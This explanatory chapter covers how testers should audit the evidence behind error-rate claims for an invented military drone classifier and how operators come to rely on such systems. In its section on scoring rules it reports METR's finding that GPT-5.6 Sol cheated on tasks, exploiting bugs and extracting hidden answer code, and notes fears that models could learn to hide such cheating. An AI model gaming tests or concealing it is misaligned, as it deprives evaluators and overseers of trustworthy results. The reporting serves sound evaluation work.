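To check the numbers in an assurance case, someone has to work out from the evidence file how the testers got them. In the invented drone example, version 2 of the software wrongly marked 12 of 1,000 civilian vehicles as military, and the army wants to claim that it will wrongly mark at most 2 per cent in use. There are about a dozen ways to doubt the figure of 12, and each item in a good evidence file answers one of them.

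### What the software learned from

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) advises government teams that test systems during development. It notes that people in machine learning often say "the intelligence is in the data" and not in the code. The guidebook says testers should ideally know how the developers cleaned, converted, supplemented and divided their data, because faults in the data can end up in the model. One example is "giraffing", in which a model trained on too many pictures with giraffes and too few without them finds giraffes where there are none. If nearly every clip in the drone software's training footage contained a tank, the software could do the same with tanks.

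Testers also need to know who labelled the footage and by what rule. Suppose the labellers treated every vehicle in a military convoy as military, including a hired civilian water tanker. The software would learn to mark civilian tankers as military. If the same people labelled the test footage by the same rule, the test would count those marks as correct, and adding more footage labelled this way would not expose the error. A reviewer could catch it by reading the labelling instructions, or by having someone else relabel a few dozen clips without seeing the software's marks.

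Some of the training footage may be synthetic, meaning that a simulator or another model produced it. Synthetic footage is useful for scenes that are rare or dangerous to film. But the guidebook warns that a model trained on synthetic data will work in the field only if those data share the relevant patterns with real data, and usually nobody knows in advance which patterns the model will rely on. If every simulated tank casts an unnaturally sharp shadow, the model may learn to look for sharp shadows. Testers can compare its performance on real and synthetic clips, provided that the file identifies which clips are synthetic.

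Testers may also doubt whether the test footage was new to the software. Developers commonly set aside 10 to 30 per cent of their data for testing. If they divide the footage at random, the same lorry may appear in a training clip from 9.00 and a test clip from 9.01, and software that had memorised the lorry would identify it correctly. A search for duplicates would not reveal this, because no clip is in both sets, so a reviewer would need to know where and when each clip was filmed.

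The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational tests, in which users try a system under realistic conditions. It distinguishes four sets of data. Developers build the model with *training* data and tune it with *validation* data. They share a *test* set with the testers, so that both sides evaluate the model in the same way. The testers also keep an *independent test* set to themselves, which has no items in common with the other three. So testers need to see the developers' data, but developers must not see the independent test set. If the army gives the developer the clips on which version 2 failed, so that the developer can fix the problem, those clips are no longer independent evidence about version 3.

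The manual also says the independent set should contain examples unlike the training data and allow for erroneous inputs. Such a set is useful for finding weaknesses, but the error rate on it is not an estimate of the error rate in use. If the testers add 50 civilian lorries under netting to a random sample of traffic, they should report the results for the two groups separately.

Two short documents help readers find all this. A data card describes where a dataset came from, how people collected and labelled it, and what it is for. A model card describes a model's intended use, its results under various conditions, and its limitations. AI researchers proposed both in 2018, calling the data card a "datasheet for datasets" after the sheets that manufacturers supply with electronic components. The manual requires both cards in the test strategy for a military AI system. Because the cards are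 summaries, often written by the developer, testers can use them to decide what to check. For example, if a card describes the weather in the footage as "varied", someone still has to count the clips for each type of weather.

### What the testers ran

The file has to identify the exact software version and its settings. Image software of this kind usually gives each vehicle a score and marks it if the score exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces the number of wrong marks, but also the number of correct ones. In the example, the 92 per cent detection rate came from version 1. If the developer got from 30 wrong marks down to 12 partly by raising the threshold, version 2 may find far fewer military vehicles. An army that quoted the 92 per cent from version 1 with the 1.2 per cent from version 2 would be claiming a combination of results that neither version has been shown to achieve.

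The model installed on an aircraft may be yet another version, because developers often compress a model to fit the small onboard computer. The manual tells testers to consider how compression or conversion affects the model. Testing the full model on a workstation does not show these effects.

The raw results should include the clip, the label and the software's output for each vehicle, along with the camera, altitude, place, time and weather. Testers need the output because the right answer for a civilian vehicle is no mark, and software that crashes also makes no mark. An analysis program that treats missing output as "no mark" will count every crash on a civilian vehicle as a success. A reviewer with the raw output and the analysis code could find this mistake in an afternoon.

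Testers also leave out some data, often for good reasons. Suppose they discarded 60 clips because the picture was too poor, and the software had wrongly marked 10 of the vehicles in them. The full count would then be 22 of 1,060, or 2.1 per cent, before any allowance for chance. Whether the 60 clips belong in the count depends on whether analysts will have to work with pictures like that. Reasonable people could decide either way, but they need to know that the clips exist. The file should list each exclusion and the reason for it, preferably with evidence that the testers gave the reason before they saw the results.

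### Results by condition

Suppose that, unlike in the earlier illustration of a sustained doubt, the testers did film in dust. The file gives the weather for each clip, and 100 of the 1,000 vehicles were in blowing dust. Sorting the results by weather gives this:

| Weather | Civilian vehicles | Wrongly marked | Rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 900 | 4 | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| Dust | 100 | 8 | 8% | 14% |
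| All | 1,000 | 12 | 1.2% | 1.9% |

The upper bounds come from the same method as the 1.9 per cent for the whole test. In clear weather, the software is well within the army's limit. In dust, its error rate is four times the limit and could plausibly be as high as 14 per cent. The overall figure is an average of the two, weighted by how much dust there was during filming. When the software is in use, its expected error rate is about 2 per cent if a fifth of the vehicles pass in dust, and over 4 per cent if half do. The top claim covers open desert in daylight, which includes dusty afternoons.

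Anyone who sorts results in enough ways will eventually find a group that looks bad, but the raw results let testers check whether luck is a likely explanation. If dust made no difference, the chance of finding at least 8 of the 12 errors among those 100 vehicles would be about three in a million. Finding at least 3 of the 12 in a group of 100 would happen by luck about one time in nine, so a tester who tried 20 such groups should expect to see it about twice. The file should therefore record which comparisons the testers planned and how many they tried.

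Testers may know least about a condition in which the software made no errors, if the test included few examples of it. If the software got all ten vehicles on wet ground right, the upper bound on its error rate there would still be 26 per cent. The data may also lack some combinations of conditions. The 1,000 vehicles could include many that were dusty and many in low sun, but no dusty vehicle in low sun. The manual suggests measuring whether features that occur together in use also occur together in the data.

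The army can now restrict its claim to clear weather, or ask the developer to repair the software and then test it again. The second test would have to be large. As the previous section showed, 149 vehicles without an error are enough to support a claim that the error rate is at most 2 per cent. But software with a true error rate of 1 per cent would pass that test only about 22 per cent of the time. The same software would pass a test that allows 12 errors in 1,000 vehicles about 79 per cent of the time, but that test would require filming 1,000 civilian vehicles in dust.

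### How a scoring rule changes a result

A scoring rule defines what counts as a success or a failure. A recent test of a civilian AI model shows how much can depend on this rule, though it may sound like a formality for vehicles.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It tried to measure the model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time. The length is the time a human would need, not the time the model runs, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains. METR (2026) found that the model often cheated, either by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies that the task ruled out. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public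 model it had evaluated with the same setup, and reported the result in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range in which the tasks give reliable results |

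The model and the attempts are the same in every row, yet the highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest. Counting cheating as failure measures how well the model does the tasks as set, while counting it as success measures how often the model gets a passing result by any means, which might interest someone who worries about hacking. Leaving out the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which explains the very wide interval for that estimate.

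METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It also thinks that the prompts and exact task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so these belong in an evidence file too. METR already had a standard rule, which is a considerable safeguard, because a developer who chose the rule after seeing the results could pick the number it liked best and truthfully report it as the test's outcome.

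The drone software can benefit from a flaw in the test, even though it can't plan to cheat. Suppose all the military vehicles in the footage were on the army's training range, with the same fence in the background. Software that had learned to recognise the fence would score very well. A reviewer would have to watch the clips to notice, because a rule that counts correct marks can't distinguish recognising the fence from recognising the vehicles.

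### Users, attackers and known failures

Tests of the software alone don't show whether the analyst will catch its mistakes. The manual therefore calls for operational testers to examine how well users can predict and interpret what the system does, and whether they notice and react when it behaves unexpectedly. The trial record should include the conditions as well as the result. Analysts who reject three out of four wrong marks in clear weather may not do so in dust, because they are looking at the same poor picture that caused the software's errors. The trial should also involve people like the eventual users. A developer's own engineers know how the software tends to behave, and they are unlikely to be tired from a night shift.

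The 1.2 per cent is an estimate for ordinary traffic, but an enemy who wants to fool the software will not choose vehicles at random. The manual requires security tests against deliberate attacks, including evasion, in which somebody designs an input to deceive the software, and data poisoning, in which somebody tampers with the data. A report that the test attackers found nothing is worth little unless the reader also knows who they were, how long they tried and how much they knew about the software. Two days of failed attacks by people who had only the finished product would be weak evidence that the software could withstand a hostile state with a stolen copy.

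The file should also contain known failures. The manual tells test teams to record the issues they find and any unexpected behaviour. In the drone example, the most useful records may be those of the 30 wrong marks by version 1. If many of those were also made in dust, retraining has fixed the software for clear weather but not for dust, which is the harder problem.

Projects do seem to find such problems. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, surveyed officials from ten military AI projects. Six reported that their teams had identified risks in operational use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The other four teams may not have searched thoroughly enough to find any.

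### How far into the software testers can look

The Pentagon's guidebook uses the term "visibility" for access to information about how a model makes its decisions. People outside the development team should have enough visibility to judge when they can trust the model for its intended purpose. The guidebook treats visibility as a source of evidence for an "assurance package", which is close to an assurance case. It also repeats Tate's three conditions for a trustworthy system almost word for word.

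Access comes in degrees. In this table, each row adds something to the row above it.

| What testers can reach | What they can establish | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The complete drone system | How often wrong marks reach the analyst's screen in the tested conditions | Whether the camera, the software or the display caused them |
| The marking software, with clips of their choice | Error rates by condition, and whether a small change to a picture changes the answer | How close the software came to other errors |
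| Its scores and diagnostics | Which vehicles it nearly got wrong, and which parts of a picture influence it | Whether this holds for pictures unlike those in the test |
| Its design and weights (the learned parameters) | Whether the copy on the aircraft is the copy in the test, and which altered pictures fool it | What it saw in training |
| Training data and methods | Overlap with the test, labelling errors and gaps, and whether the developer's results are reproducible | Whether next year's traffic will resemble any of this data |

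Testers are in a weak position when they have only the complete system, but the guidebook acknowledges that this will happen. It advises them to design tests around the known weaknesses of machine learning, such as poor worst-case performance and sensitivity to tiny changes in the input, and to use simulation heavily.

Testers can do much more if they choose their own clips. For example, they can use metamorphic testing, which works even if nobody knows the correct answer for a picture. The tester changes the picture in a way that shouldn't matter, such as brightening it slightly, and checks whether the answer stays the same. In the drone example, the testers could add artificial dust to the 900 clear clips and count how many answers change. Artificial dust isn't real dust, but this would be an easy way to find out whether the eight errors are part of a pattern.

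Another method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), makes many small alterations to one picture, such as blanking out patches. It then fits a simple linear model to the resulting outputs to estimate which patches influenced them most. It doesn't need access to the software's internals. But according to the guidebook, it works best when the output is a continuous number, so testers who see the scores will learn more from it than testers who see only "mark" or "no mark".

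Some methods require the training data. To find out how much the software relies on an infrared channel, for example, testers could remove the channel, retrain the software and compare the results.

It is debatable how much of this is necessary. The guidebook argues that test cases usually cover a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so a model can do well by luck, and people need assurance that it decides for the right reasons. For the stated claim, the upper bound already allows for luck, as long as the 1,000 vehicles are a fair sample. As with the opaque software in the first section, the reasons matter mainly for conditions that nobody tested. The guidebook makes this point too, in its chapter on contracts.

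A model's weights alone may not reveal the reasons for its behaviour. The guidebook acknowledges that theory has not yet produced practical tools for predicting when a model will work. A drone tester who had to choose between the weights and the training footage would probably do better with the footage, because it would show whether the software had been trained on images of civilian lorries in dust.

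For METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided the final model and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering. This access was enough to find a lot of cheating. But METR worries that later models might learn to hide such behaviour instead of giving it up. It says an ordinary evaluation before release can't rule this out, because doing so would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

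### Rules on access, and what vendors hold back

On paper, American operational testers are in a strong position. Manual 5000.101 requires programme managers to ensure that test organisations get the model's training data and technical specifications. It also directs test organisations to help shape contracts so that testers obtain the model's design, trained parameters and training methods, as well as access to the developer's computing environment. This corresponds to the last row of the table.

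Both Pentagon documents appear to be current. The Department of Defense's *DoD Issuances*, which includes a manual from as recently as February 2026, lists Manual 5000.101 without amendments. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, whose latest entry is from April 2026, shows no successor to the guidebook, which is only advisory. However, Manual 5000.101 has a large gap, because it excludes generative AI (which writes text or makes images) and reinforcement learning (in which software learns by trial and error) until test procedures for them mature. It would therefore cover the army's image classifier but not a language model that drafts plans for a headquarters.

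In practice, testers' access depends on the contract. Companies may regard their training data, their methods for making synthetic data and the details of their models as intellectual property. According to the guidebook, the contract determines how much of a contractor's data the government can see, and so limits how far anyone can verify the data. If a test team discovers after the contract is signed that it needs the training footage, it will have to negotiate for it, probably at a bad price.

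The companies' reluctance is understandable, since a well-labelled dataset may be most of what a small firm owns, and a leak to a competitor could ruin the firm. The manual mentions access to the developer's computing environment, which may help because testers could inspect the data there without taking copies.

The guidebook proposes putting a price on access. Testers would estimate how much testing time or money each piece of information would save, and advise the programme manager before the contract exists. In some cases, the government could invite bids at several levels of access. In the drone example, a vendor might charge extra for access to its training footage. If the footage contains hardly any dust, the army could have the vendor retrain the software before paying anyone to film another 1,000 vehicles. Without the footage, it might pay for that test only to find that the software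 fails. This is a sensible way to bargain, though it works best when there are several bidders.

Contracts should also cover instruments that record what the software does in the field. Developers often use these instruments while building a system, then remove them from the finished product to save weight and power. The guidebook recommends considering whether to keep them, because they help diagnose failures and judge whether a good result came from a good decision.

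All of this assumes that the army knows which components use AI. A camera supplier might add a learned component that sharpens the picture before it reaches the marking software, and not mention it because the contract was for a camera. On dusty footage, that component could turn a blurred roof rack into something like a gun barrel. The testers would blame the marking software, or they would test it on footage from another camera and miss the problem. To prevent this, contracts could require every supplier to list its learned components and report changes to them.

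The Pentagon has made some progress on the general rules. In November 2025, it issued a new manual on contractors' technical data. According to the contracting website AFACPO, the manual replaces one from 1993 and covers software data from the invitation to bid until after the award. Involving testers early enough to influence contracts is harder. In an audit of test policy, GAO made 13 recommendations, including that testers take part in planning acquisitions. The department fully agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. In August 2026, members of Congress complained in a letter that the department had not yet addressed any of the recommendations (Office of Senator Warren, 2026).

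### Who the testers answer to

Testers with full access may still be unable to report what they find. METR was unusually open about this when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published report. METR says that, by informal understanding, the staff checked only for confidential information, and that METR changed none of its conclusions. But it also says that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on private information, so the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Readers of any test report would benefit from a similar note. In the drone example, it would state who chose the 1,000 vehicles, who paid the testers, and who could have stopped them from reporting the dust.

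In the United States, the main institutional answer to this problem is the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. Congress created it in 1983, after scandals over weapons that had not worked as promised. The office oversees the armed services' operational tests, and its director reports to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress, not to the people buying the weapon. The office also issued Manual 5000.101.

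On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilian and 15 military positions. According to his memo, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), an internal review had found functions that were redundant or not required by law, and these were slowing the delivery of the best systems to the troops. The memo said that the office would keep the functions required by law and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. The order also ended contractor staff's work for the office within a week, although the office could request such support again after 60 days.

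A year later, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reported that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. The remaining staff had more programmes each, programmes in fields they didn't know, or both. They also had trouble getting test data for about two months when a support contract stopped, because an outside contractor managed the data. Much of this comes from interviews with the staff, who have an interest in the size of their office, and it isn't specific to AI. But the problem with data access and the numbers of positions don't depend on anyone's opinion. According to the letter from members of Congress, by May 2026 the department had not provided any analysis to justify the cuts.

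Figures for the office's earlier staff vary. Military Times (2025) reported 94 people, while the letter from Congress mentions 126 authorised civilian positions. GAO's tables add up to 89 civilian positions in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026, so the office has recovered somewhat. The number of programmes it oversees fell from 265 to 173. GAO attributes this to several factors, so the fall can't all be blamed on the staff cuts.

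The Pentagon also has few specialists in responsible AI. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that their division had filled three of its ten authorised positions as of February 2026. Its officials did not expect to fill the others while their parent office was restructuring.

Manual 5000.101 gives testers a right to evidence, but someone needs the time and knowledge to read it. If the invented army were the US Army, the test office's land warfare group would presumably oversee its drone software. That group had 19 authorised civilian positions in May 2025, 4 in June 2025 and 5 in January 2026.

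## What operators need to know to rely on a system correctly

The analyst who confirms or rejects the drone software's marks has a few seconds for each one and will never open the evidence file. So the testers' findings have to reach the analyst in a much shorter form, and they help only if they affect which marks the analyst believes. The goal is appropriate reliance, which means using a system where it is dependable and overriding it where it is not.

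Operators can rely on a system too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its reliability justifies. It can lead to errors of commission, such as confirming a wrong mark, and errors of omission, such as overlooking a tank because the software did not mark it. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a system's advice in favour of one's own judgement, despite evidence that the advice is better. An analyst with this tendency might reject correct marks and miss a column of tanks.

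### How many marks to believe

Suppose that 5 per cent of the vehicles in the area are military, and that version 2 of the software marks 90 per cent of them in any weather. In the test, it wrongly marked 4 of 900 civilian vehicles in clear weather and 8 of 100 in blowing dust. For every 1,000 vehicles that pass, the analyst should then expect roughly this:

| Per 1,000 vehicles | Clear weather | Dust |
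|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles | 50 | 50 |
| Correct marks (90% of 50) | 45 | 45 |
| Civilian vehicles | 950 | 950 |
| Wrong marks | 950 × 4/900 = 4.2 | 950 × 8/100 = 76 |
| All marks | 49.2 | 121 |
| Share of marks that are correct | 45/49.2 = 91% | 45/121 = 37% |

In general, if a share $p$ of the vehicles is military, and the software marks a share $d$ of the military vehicles and a share $f$ of the civilian ones, the share of marks that are correct is

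$$\frac{pd}{pd+(1-p)f}$$

Dust has such a large effect because civilian vehicles outnumber military ones 19 to 1, so even a modest error rate on civilian vehicles produces more marks than all the real targets do.

The overall error rate of 1.2 per cent would mislead the analyst in both clear weather and dust. It implies about 11 wrong marks per 1,000 vehicles, which would make 80 per cent of marks correct. The true figure is higher than that in clear weather and less than half that in dust.

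The reliability of a mark depends on the traffic as much as the weather. On a road to an enemy barracks, where half the vehicles are military, 92 per cent of marks would be correct even in dust. On a road where only 1 vehicle in 100 is military, 67 per cent would be correct in clear weather and 10 per cent in dust. Testers can measure how often the software errs in each condition, but they don't know what share of the traffic will be military when analysts use it. Someone, probably an intelligence officer, has to estimate that share and combine it with the test results before the shift begins, because few analysts will do the arithmetic while watching a screen.

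The 37 per cent is a rough figure. It rests on a test of 100 vehicles, and the true share of correct marks could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to just over half. It is also based on the assumption that the software finds as many military vehicles in dust as in clear weather, which is probably optimistic. An analyst could remember the figure as "probably fewer than half" and lose little.

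A human check removes some of the wrong marks, but it may not remove enough. If the analyst confirmed nine in ten of the correct marks and rejected three in four of the wrong ones, about 97 per cent of the confirmed marks would be correct in clear weather, but only 68 per cent in dust. To reach 97 per cent in dust, the analyst would have to reject all but one of the 76 wrong marks, and the poor picture makes it unlikely that they would reject even three in four. Relying on the system correctly in dust may therefore mean treating a mark only as a reason to point another sensor at the vehicle or to wait until it drives out of the cloud.

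### What a screen can show in the time available

The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by an expert committee, divides what an operator can learn from a system into two parts. Display transparency lets the operator understand in real time what the system is doing. Explainability provides the reasons for an action or a recommendation afterward. In the drone example, a display might show that the software is working, that the camera has lost focus, or that a mark only just exceeded the threshold. An explanation might be that the software marked a vehicle because of its tracks and turret.

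The committee thinks display transparency suits time pressure better than explanations do. In fast operations, people decide from what the display shows at that moment, and explanations mostly help by improving their mental model of how the system works for the next occasion. When there is time to read, both the display and explanations can affect the decision directly. For example, an analyst watching a lorry that will leave the frame in five seconds has no time to study an explanation, but could study one when reviewing the day's marks in the evening.

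The National Academies committee cites Miller (2021), who argues that operators in demanding military settings are too busy to evaluate a system while they use it, so transparency has to come beforehand, in training and briefings, or afterward, in debriefings and after-action reviews. The committee leaves the matter to research. For the drone software, the best time to inform the analyst probably depends on how fast the information changes. The analyst can learn in a briefing that marks are unreliable in dust, but dust can arrive in the middle of a shift, so the screen should show when it does.

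*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado et al., 2016) reports an experiment that suggests how a better display can help operators. Participants played the operator of several unmanned vehicles, and for each mission a software agent recommended a first-choice plan and a second choice. Each participant completed eight missions with each of three versions of the display, and the agent's recommendation was wrong in three of every eight. The least detailed version showed basic information, the next added the agent's reasoning, and the most detailed also showed its uncertainty.

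According to the National Academies summary, showing participants the agent's reasoning increased correct acceptance of its advice by 11 per cent and correct rejection by 12 per cent. Adding the agent's uncertainty increased correct acceptance by only 2 per cent more, but correct rejection by another 14 per cent. Participants took no longer to respond, and their workload did not rise. They also trusted the agent more when they had this extra information, which is a good result only because they also became better at rejecting bad advice.

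It is less clear that a similar display would help the drone analyst in dust. The agent in the experiment made mistakes because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report. A participant who knew that information and could see the agent's reasoning could easily notice a mismatch. The drone analyst could do the same if they knew that a convoy of civilian water tankers was due at noon and the software started marking tankers. In dust, the analyst has no such outside information, and the display would show reasoning based on details that the dust obscures for both the analyst and the software.

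Other studies broadly support display transparency. The National Academies committee cites a review of 15 studies by Wickens and colleagues (2022), which found that transparency helps people who have lost track of what an automated system is doing. But the committee notes that the studies varied widely in what they displayed, so nobody can yet say which information is most valuable. Their results also conflict on whether showing a system's uncertainty increases workload.

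The results for explanations are more worrying. Studies cited by the National Academies committee, like the research on trust described earlier, link explanations to over-reliance, even when the explanations contain nothing useful. An explanation also takes time to read, so a bad one wastes the analyst's attention as well as reducing accuracy. A more promising design would have the analyst classify each vehicle before the software's mark appears on the screen. This takes a few seconds, but it gives the analyst an independent opinion to compare with the software's.

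### Who follows bad advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment with 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. They judged from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with 7 or 10 seconds per aircraft and some of its features hidden. In most of these rounds, after answering, they received a suggestion, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Half the descriptions of the adviser said that it had been extensively tested and trained for these conditions, and the rest said that testing was still under way. The suggestion was right or wrong at random.

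Horowitz and Kahn combined people's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of it into one index. Their main result is that, with other factors held constant, people at the bottom of the index changed their answers after AI advice 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people in the middle and 16 per cent for those at the top. They interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. If they are right, a half-day introduction to AI could make some analysts more likely to defer to the drone software.

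About half the suggestions were correct, so changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake. A better measure of appropriate reliance is how often people changed a wrong answer to a right one rather than the reverse. Among participants who had done badly in practice, the share of changes for the better rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as their AI background increased. That is good evidence for education, though there were few people at the top of the scale, and only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both questions about AI correctly. Most participants were also poor at the task itself, with an average practice score of 53 per cent where guessing would have given 50, so they had good reason to take advice.

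Soldiers might behave differently from the public. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with the 702 participants in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The error analysis covers AI advice in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check it.

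| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Average score in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of all rounds analysed | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of rounds where the advice was wrong (model estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was "extensively tested" | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was "still undergoing testing" | 4.6% | 11.4% |

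The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. The difference remains in model estimates that adjust for practice scores, AI background, trust in AI, age and sex, so being better at recognising aircraft, and therefore needing less advice, does not seem to fully explain it. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may be responsible. They cannot test this, because they did not survey the cadets before their training, and cadets differ from other students in many ways. The two surveys were also three years apart. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the results suggest training against automation bias could work, but that the cadets' training probably isn't representative of the average military at present.

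Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups often rejected correct advice, the cadets in 44.4 per cent of rounds and the public in 45.1 per cent. They conclude that algorithm aversion was more common than automation bias and that the cadets' education had not reduced it. These figures probably include many rounds in which the participant and the AI agreed. Kahn and colleagues describe limiting the analysis to advice that contradicted the participant's first answer, but it seems to include nearly every round with AI advice. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of nine conditions, there would be about 524 such rounds, and the analysis has 516. If so, a cadet who answered "enemy", received the suggestion "enemy" and kept the answer would count as having rejected correct advice.

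The last two rows of the table are the most interesting for transparency of justification. The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when they believed the adviser had been thoroughly tested, and whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no significant difference. The public in this comparison hardly responded to the description. So one sentence about testing can change how at least some operators behave.

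In the experiment, the adviser described as well tested was right no more often than the other, and the cadets had no way of finding this out. A similar sentence about the drone software, "extensively tested in desert conditions", would be true but would encourage the analyst to trust marks in dust, where most of them are wrong. A description of testing needs to name the conditions in which the software did badly as well as those in which it was tested.

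The experiment measured only errors of commission, so it cannot show whether people stop looking for what a system has missed. At the rates assumed above, the drone software would leave 5 of every 50 military vehicles unmarked, and an analyst who looked only at what the software had marked would miss all 5.

### Wood's case for predictability

Wood (2024), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Explainable AI in the military domain* that operators need to be able to predict what a system will do but usually don't need to know why. Wood points out that soldiers have used autonomous weapons for decades without explanations. An anti-radiation missile, for example, homes in on radio signals like those from radar stations. Its operators have to know when it will work and when it won't, which they can learn in training without becoming engineers.

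For more complex systems, he argues that explanations would be of limited use during a mission. If nobody is supervising the system, nobody will read them, and an explanation given in advance would be too long to use because it would have to cover every object, angle and kind of light the system might meet. If somebody is supervising, a short explanation will leave out some of the factors that affected the decision, and a full one will take too long to read in combat.

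Explanations can also be wrong or uninformative. In an example Wood borrows from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, software highlights the parts of a dog's picture that count as evidence for "Siberian husky", and then those that count as evidence for "transverse flute". The two heat maps look almost the same, but an operator who saw only the first might find it convincing.

Wood's larger worry is that once armies have explanations, they may conclude that anyone with general training can operate any explainable system, and explainability may become a "check box" that makes a deployment look responsible. He would rather have each system work with a human who knows it as a handler knows a combat dog. The handler cannot see into the dog's mind, but can predict the dog better than an animal psychologist who understands dogs in general. Wood says he can distinguish six kinds of sniffing by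 his own dog, including one that means there is food nearby. A written guide would not help a stranger much, because a stranger who read that sniffing for food is "faster and more frantic" would not know how the dog usually sniffs.

This is a strong argument against relying on explanations while the lorry is in the frame. It is a weaker argument for relying on familiarity instead, because operators need feedback to become familiar with a system. A dog handler usually finds out within a minute whether there was food, but a drone analyst who confirms a mark may never learn what the vehicle was. After a month of clear weather in which nine marks in ten were correct, the analyst would feel the software was reliable and would be badly prepared for the first dust storm. Kahn and colleagues cite a supporting review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which found that people made more automation-bias errors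 with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied.

Explanations can also make a system more predictable if people study them in training. An analyst who had learned about the tyre tracks in the earlier example could predict that the software would do worse on tarmac. Wood accepts that explanations help the engineers who design and repair systems. The National Academies committee thinks they also help operators, when they are not in the middle of making a decision. The remaining disagreement is about whether operators gain enough from studying explanations in training to justify the risk of overconfidence. None of the experiments above tested that.

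Both sides of the argument about reliance cite the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. Wood quotes an account that blames overconfidence in the ship's Aegis combat system, together with a poor interface. Kahn and colleagues instead describe too little reliance, writing that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. In both accounts, the crew needed to know which information on their screens to trust, and neither suggests that they needed an explanation of how Aegis worked.

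### Accounting for a mistake afterwards

People other than operators also have an interest in explanations. *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability*, by Article 36, a British organisation that works on harm from weapons, argues that people can more easily be held to account for using a technology if its inner workings are intelligible. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a study of transparency in military AI, expects armed forces to prefer voluntary measures that give operators a general understanding of a system, though such measures do not fully address accountability.

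Suppose the analyst confirmed a mark on a family's car in dust, and somebody acted on it. An inquiry would try to establish whether the software, the training, the briefing or the analyst was at fault. Wood thinks it is reasonable to hold handlers responsible for their animals' mistakes, and presumably the same applies to the analyst. But this is fair only if the analyst could have known that the mark was doubtful, and a feeling of familiarity leaves no record for an inquiry to examine. Wood himself says that dog owners respond to cues they can't put into words.

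The inquiry mostly needs a record rather than an explanation. The record should include the clip, the software version, the score for the vehicle, everything on the analyst's screen, and how long the analyst took to answer. It would show, for example, whether the screen had warned of dust and whether the analyst had two seconds or twenty. Engineers could then rerun the clip to try to find out why the software marked the car. Wood recommends explanation for this kind of troubleshooting, among other uses. His warning about misleading explanations also applies here, perhaps more strongly, because a plausible but false heat map could clear someone at fault or ruin an innocent person.

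### From the testers to the operator and back

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) presents training, design and organisational processes as remedies for automation bias. All three can be used to tell the analyst what the testers found.

Training can give analysts the feedback they don't get in operations. They would confirm or reject the software's marks on clips for which the testers know the correct answers, and find out after each clip whether they were right. The clips should include plenty of the software's failures. The mix of vehicles also matters. If a course used equal numbers of military and civilian vehicles to keep analysts interested, 92 per cent of the marks in dust would be correct, and analysts would learn to trust marks they should doubt in operations.

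The screen should show the system's limits in a form that the analyst can use for the decision at hand. A warning such as "Dust: in tests, probably fewer than half of marks correct" would be more useful to the analyst than the software's score for the vehicle. The analyst can read a score of 0.9 as a 90 per cent chance of being right only if testers have checked the scores against results in the same conditions and for similar traffic.

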